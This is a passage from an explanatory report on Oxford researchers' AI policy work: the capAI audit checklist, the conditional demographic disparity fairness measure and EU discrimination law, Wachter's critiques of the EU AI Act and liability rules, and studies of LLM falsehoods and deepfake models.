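Critics use the term "ethics washing" for adopting voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The best-known accusation against the EU guidelines came from Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the Expert Group that wrote them. Three weeks before publication, he told a European Parliament panel that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". He also complained that they no longer contained any "red lines", meaning uses of AI that should never be allowed.

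In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, another member, the consumer advocate Ursula Pachl, says Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, was responsible for the removal of that phrase. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. DigitalEurope, whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, also had a representative on the AI4People committee. Metzinger repeated the charge in an op-ed after publication, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes him as calling the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject".

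Smuha replies that the group adopted the text by consensus, that no member used their right to publish a dissent, and that the sharpest disagreements were often not between industry and the other members. She adds that in June 2019 the same group called for the EU to consider mandatory oversight of AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Her reply is a good answer to the claim that the guidelines were meant to prevent legislation, especially as the AI Act later banned several practices. It is a weaker answer to Metzinger's complaint about the text, because although consensus stops companies from imposing their wording, it makes it easier for them to resist wording they dislike.

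Floridi had industry ties of his own. The University of Oxford's *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, a submission to the UK's national assessment of university research, claims that his work changed the AI policies of Microsoft and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young. The supporting evidence includes his foreword to a 2018 Microsoft publication on the future of AI, his seat on an Ernst & Young advisory panel, and a letter from a Microsoft director praising his influence. This evidence shows that he worked with both companies and that Microsoft valued his work, but it doesn't show which policies changed.

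Floridi treated the general charge as a real danger. He distinguished "ethics bluewashing" (making unsupported claims about how ethical a system is) from "ethics shopping" (picking whichever principles justify what a company already does) and "ethics lobbying" (using self-regulation to delay necessary laws). He also held that ethics should demand more than the law does and could not replace the law. Checking a company's claims can expose bluewashing, and this was one purpose of his group's next project.

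### capAI

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act required companies to carry out a conformity assessment of each high-risk system, usually by themselves, but gave little detail on how. In March 2022 researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute, Oxford's Saïd Business School and the University of Bologna published capAI, a procedure for doing so. *Academics launch new report to help protect society from unethical AI* (Floridi, Taddeo and Mökander, 2022) quotes Taddeo's view that little had been done to help organisations check their systems against ethical principles. Mittelstadt made a similar complaint about missing methods.

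*capAI* is an example of ethics-based auditing, which checks an organisation's conduct or its AI systems against stated principles. It first collects 106 cases of ethical failure in AI, of which half involved privacy and 31% bias. It then sets out an internal review protocol, a confidential checklist of 40 items spread over a system's life. A company that develops software to screen job applicants' CVs would use the protocol roughly as follows.

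| Stage | Items | What the company records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 9 | Its values, who is responsible for upholding them, what the software is for and how well it must perform |
| Development | 11 | Where the training CVs came from, whether they are representative and lawful to use, and the model's risks |
| Evaluation | 11 | Results on new CVs and for protected groups, patterns of error, and the plan for release |
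| Operation | 7 | How it will notice declining accuracy, handle complaints and update the model |
| Retirement | 2 | The risks of switching the software off, and what will happen to applicants' records |

Each item is assigned to a specific type of employee, from the data scientist to the senior manager responsible for AI. The company must set its performance criteria at the design stage, so that it cannot pick flattering ones after seeing the results. For the development stage, the authors warn that engineers may rate applicants more highly for having attended the same computer-science academy as them. A model trained on those ratings would learn the same preference.

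At the evaluation stage, the company has to choose what counts as fair. Say 200 men and 100 women apply, and 100 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The software shortlists 60 of the qualified men, 18 of the qualified women, and nobody else. It fails a test of equal selection rates, because it picked 30% of the men and 18% of the women, but passes a test of equal opportunity, because it picked 60% of the qualified applicants of each sex. Both measures are on capAI's long list, and the company decides which to use and how large a gap to tolerate.

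Two shorter documents are for people outside the company. The summary datasheet contains the twelve entries for the EU's public database, such as the provider's name, the software's purpose and the countries where it is on sale. The authors describe the datasheet as covering performance, but no entry is specifically for test results. The external scorecard is optional and covers purpose, values, data and governance. A rejected applicant could learn from it whether the software uses protected characteristics such as age, and whom to complain to, but not why she was rejected. The authors suggest adding a numerical risk score, although their sample scorecard doesn't have one.

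### What capAI could not settle

Most of the 40 items concern whether the company has defined, documented or assessed something. Three require the model to meet performance criteria that the company wrote itself. A careless employer could set low criteria, describe them accurately and complete the checklist. The authors acknowledge part of this problem, calling the choice between conflicting values "fundamentally a political question".

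They also argue that an audit can reduce bluewashing if an independent auditor carries it out and the results are public. By default, capAI meets neither condition, because the company assesses itself and keeps the full protocol confidential. The authors also worry that technology companies might use inside knowledge of auditing to obtain weaker standards. They disclose that Floridi had sat on the Expert Group and that Taddeo chaired the board of Noovle, an Italian cloud-computing company.

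The authors claimed that capAI satisfied every requirement for self-assessment in the draft Act. The final Act defines AI more narrowly and adds rules for general-purpose models, which capAI does not cover. Most of the technical standards are unfinished, so nobody can yet be sure that completing the 40 items would be enough. The authors promised regular updates to version 1.0, but there is little public evidence of revisions or of companies using the procedure.

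There is better evidence about ethics-based auditing in general. In *Operationalising AI Governance Through Ethics-Based Auditing* (2022), Jakob Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and underwent an audit. The main difficulties were applying the same standards across a decentralised company, deciding which systems to audit, and measuring whether the audit had changed anything. These are familiar management problems, and a better checklist would not solve most of them.

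If the CV software runs on another company's large language model, its developer may be unable to say what data went into that model, and so cannot properly complete capAI's development stage. In *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Floridi proposed splitting the work into three parts. Auditors would examine how the model's developer is run, test the model before release, and separately assess each product that other companies build on it. The CV software would get its own audit, which could draw on the results of the first two parts. They acknowledged the scheme's limits, and that it may not be possible for anyone to audit such models adequately.

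## Testing for discrimination and advising EU and UK lawmakers

capAI lets each company choose how to measure fairness. In 2020 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argued that no measure could settle whether an automated system breaks EU discrimination law.

### How EU courts judge discrimination

EU law bans indirect discrimination, which happens when a rule that applies equally to everyone puts a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. The person suing must show the disadvantage, and the employer or lender must then justify the rule.

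The law sets no fixed threshold for how large the disadvantage must be. If an employer's software rejects more women than men, a court must decide whether to compare all applicants, only qualified ones, or everyone who saw the advertisement. It must also decide whether the gap is large enough to matter and whether the employer's reason justifies it. Wachter and colleagues call this flexibility "contextual equality" and think it is deliberate and worth keeping. They object to developers fixing a threshold in code because that takes the decision away from the courts.

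They also think that the courts' usual methods will not work for algorithms. Judges have often relied on common sense instead of statistics, since it is easy to see that a rule against part-time workers might disadvantage women. Few people have a similar intuition about whom a rule based on browsing history would disadvantage. An applicant whose CV a program rejected may not know that she has grounds to complain.

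When courts do use statistics, they have often asked whether the protected group makes up most of the people who lose out. This test works tolerably well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. If a company has 100 white and 10 black employees, and a rule harms 10 of the white employees and all 10 black employees, the company passes because black employees are only half of those harmed, not a majority.

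The Court of Justice's 1999 *Seymour-Smith* judgment described a better method, which is to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot satisfy the rule with the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the Court's "gold standard", but the Court has not used it consistently.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Their proposed measure lets software calculate that comparison. Let D be the protected group's share of the people rejected, and A its share of the people accepted. A demographic disparity exists if D is greater than A. If the two are equal, the protected group has the same acceptance rate as everyone else.

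Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) makes the same comparison among people who share some relevant attributes, R, such as the same exam grade. There is a disparity if

D_R > A_R

Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders had already proposed the measure in 2013, as the Oxford paper acknowledges. Wachter and colleagues connected it to EU law and recommended it as standard evidence in discrimination cases.

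Suppose a university has two departments, each with 100 applicants.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of the admitted | Women's share of the rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 35% | 60% |

Across the university, women make up 60% of rejected applicants and 35% of admitted applicants, a gap of 25 percentage points. Within each department the gap is zero, because department A admits 60% of applicants of either sex and department B admits 20%. Most of the women applied to department B.

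The example is a simplified version of a real case. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. In published data for six departments, women were 46% of the rejected and 32% of the admitted. Wachter and colleagues averaged across the departments, weighting each by its number of applicants, and found that women were 40% of the rejected and 42% of the admitted, a small gap in women's favour.

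None of this proves that either university treated women fairly. If ours gives department B few places because it has never taken seriously a subject popular with women, conditioning on department hides the discrimination. A lender could similarly make a gap disappear by conditioning on salary, even if women in that industry earn less because employers underpay them. Wachter and colleagues leave it to the courts to choose the conditions and decide how large a gap is too large.

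They recommend reporting the size of the gap instead of testing whether it is statistically significant, because a trivial gap becomes significant if a system handles millions of people. They also warn against checking every combination of attributes, which would turn up some gaps by chance. An average avoids that problem but can hide real bias, since a department that favours men can cancel out one that favours women. They advise testing separately for bias against a particular group if there is good reason beforehand to suspect it.

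The size of the gap can also be misleading when the protected group is small. One of the paper's examples is an employer that refuses to hire men with beards. About 37% of British men had facial hair, and about 0.8% of people in England and Wales were practising Sikhs. If all the Sikh men have beards, they make up about 2% of the rejected applicants and none of those accepted. CDD detects this disparity, but the gap is only two percentage points, even though the employer has rejected every Sikh man and little more than a third of the other men. A judge would need to see the rejection rates too.

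A company can also close the gap by treating the better-off group worse. The employer with the harmful rule would reach parity if it also harmed all 100 white employees. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell have themselves criticised such "levelling down" in other fairness methods.

Calculating CDD requires knowing or guessing who belongs to the protected group. Wachter and colleagues admit that their proposal implies collecting more sensitive data. The EU has since made it easier to collect such data for correcting bias.

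In a follow-up paper, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examined which fairness measures suit EU law. By their count, 13 of the 20 most popular measures fall short of European and UK discrimination law. Many popular measures compare a model's error rates across groups, which treats past decisions as the correct answers. If those decisions were biased, a model can reproduce the bias and still pass the test. The paper recommends measures that don't use past decisions as a baseline, such as CDD.

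### Amazon's adoption and the claim about the AI Act

The institute announced in December 2020, in Oxford Internet Institute's *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software* (2020), that Amazon had adopted the measure. Amazon confirms this. Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability* credits the Oxford research with inspiring the CDD measure in SageMaker Clarify, a tool that checks data and models for bias. Sanjiv Das, a finance professor who worked on Clarify, found the paper while reviewing the literature and calls CDD his favourite measure in the product. Russell was working for Amazon by the time the article appeared, but the technical documentation also supports the claim. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, refers readers to the paper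 and reuses its Berkeley figures. It defines the measure as a weighted average,

CDD = (1/n) · sum over all subgroups i of nᵢ · (Dᵢ − Aᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of people in subgroup i and n is the total. For the two departments above, this comes to zero.

The effect of the adoption is harder to judge. Clarify offers eleven bias measures for trained models, and AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* warns that they cannot all be satisfied at once, so developers have to choose among them. Amazon Science does not say how many customers have used CDD or give an example of one changing a model because of it. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, and AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises users to calculate Clarify's bias measures with their own code.

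The Oxford Internet Institute also says that CDD "has influenced" the AI Act, and the University of Oxford makes the same claim, but neither cites a provision or legislative document. The best evidence against a direct influence comes from Wachter herself, who criticises the Act in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) for neither defining bias nor discussing how to measure it. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but doesn't specify a test. The Oxford work may have helped persuade legislators that bias testing mattered, but the university offers no evidence of that.

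In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued for a right to reasonable inferences because data protection law gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they provide. Under their proposal, if a company's software inferred that a loan applicant was likely to default, the company would have to show that the data were an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference was relevant to the loan, and that the method was reliable. The applicant could then challenge the inference. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that commentaries on the GDPR have cited the proposal, but the EU has not enacted it.

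### Wachter's criticisms of the AI Act

Wachter blames lobbying for many of the Act's weaknesses. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove most of the rules on general-purpose models. She attributes this largely to Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, French and German developers that many hoped would rival OpenAI. The three governments argued that the rules would stifle such newcomers and leave the EU more dependent on the United States. They got weaker rules, and within days of the final agreement Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed the governments but didn't prove their argument wrong. Wachter suspects that lobbying also explains why companies can sell high-risk systems without central approval, but calls this "speculative".

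Her criticism of self-certification is stronger. Most providers of high-risk systems do not have to publish their self-assessments. If they follow the official technical standards, the law presumes that they comply with the Act. Industry representatives dominate the groups that write those standards, while civil society organisations attend as non-voting observers. Companies can therefore help write the rules and then certify their own compliance. Regulators can demand the paperwork, but Wachter doubts that they will have the time or money to check much of it.

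She also objects to the exceptions. For example, a provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list only performs a "preparatory task" and start selling it without waiting for anyone to check. Several of the bans have exceptions for the police. Most private employers, unlike lenders, do not have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights. The high-risk list also omits most insurance, recommender systems and pricing algorithms.

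Wachter thinks the Act relies too much on disclosure to regulate general-purpose models. She compares this to telling villagers that their well contains lead and leaving them to install filters. The strictest rules apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, although smaller models can also discriminate or mislead.

### Liability for harm

Two other EU laws were supposed to help people already harmed by AI. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove in court that a company's AI was at fault.

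Wachter argues that the EU's Product Liability Directive and proposed AI Liability Directive both neglect immaterial harm. If a lender refuses someone a loan because of a faulty credit score, the Product Liability Directive offers no compensation, because it excludes purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The AI Liability Directive covered fundamental rights, but those rights mostly bind governments rather than companies. It also excluded decisions in which a person had played a part, so a company might have avoided liability by adding a token human reviewer.

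The GDPR already allows compensation for non-material damage, and discrimination law has its own remedies. But people must know they have been harmed before they can use either, which is one of Wachter's main criticisms of liability law.

Wachter wants independent assessors to check high-risk systems, and the law to presume that data and models are biased until the provider shows otherwise and publishes its test results. She argues that victims should not have to prove fault. She also wants authorities to be able to order a redesign, a recall or a temporary ban, since a company may treat damages as a cost of doing business. Compulsory outside assessment would not need a new law, because Article 43(6) of the AI Act lets the Commission extend it to the other uses in Annex III. Wachter notes that the Commission could introduce it, although she writes earlier that the Act provides no route to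 it.

Others think the Act is already too strict. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report on EU competitiveness that the bloc's technology rules were holding back innovation. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value, and a bank can afford that more easily than a start-up can. The outside audits Wachter proposes would cost more, but she doesn't estimate how much more.

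EU policy has since moved further from what she wanted. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. The Product Liability Directive remains in place and covers products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026, but it still wouldn't help the woman in Lyon.

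### False answers and deepfakes

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examined another immaterial harm, caused by "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident answers that contain subtle errors. Each answer may do little damage, but together they could gradually degrade what a society knows. The researchers found only limited duties of truth in EU law, confined to particular sectors, and proposed a general duty for companies that provide language models. This duty would be hard to apply where people disagree about what is true. They want open, democratic processes to deal with this, but many details still need to be worked out.

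Will Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt studied a more immediate harm, deepfakes of real people, in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). They analysed the descriptions and download counts of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share AI models. They found almost 35,000 models adapted to produce images of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many were evidently meant for making sexual images. Someone with a powerful home computer could make such a model in 15 minutes from as few as 20 pictures.

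The models broke the sites' own terms, so the download numbers show that the sites were failing to enforce them. The numbers don't measure how many abusive images were made, since one person might download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of images. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery will do little to reduce the supply of these models if authorities pursue only the companies that sell finished apps.

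### The debate in the UK

The institute's influence in the UK is hard to trace. The University of Oxford says that Wachter and Mittelstadt's team has responded to government calls for evidence and contributed to reports from bodies such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government. The university doesn't name the reports or give an example of a policy that changed as a result.

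Parliament is now debating whether the UK needs its own AI law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for one in September 2026 after an inquiry that received more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), recommends a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI, and strong penalties for organisations whose AI damages human rights. The report's examples of harm include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason.

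The committee thinks that large developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Wachter has nearly the opposite complaint about the EU's Act, that it requires too little of those organisations. Both could be right, since the UK has no equivalent of the Act's duties on developers. The UK government still prefers to seek international agreement first.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights says its proposals need not stop AI from contributing to economic growth. But AI companies now warn that their own technology could threaten humanity's existence, and in October Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *Expert Comment* that the public, which funds and fuels that technology, should demand more than promises of growth in return.
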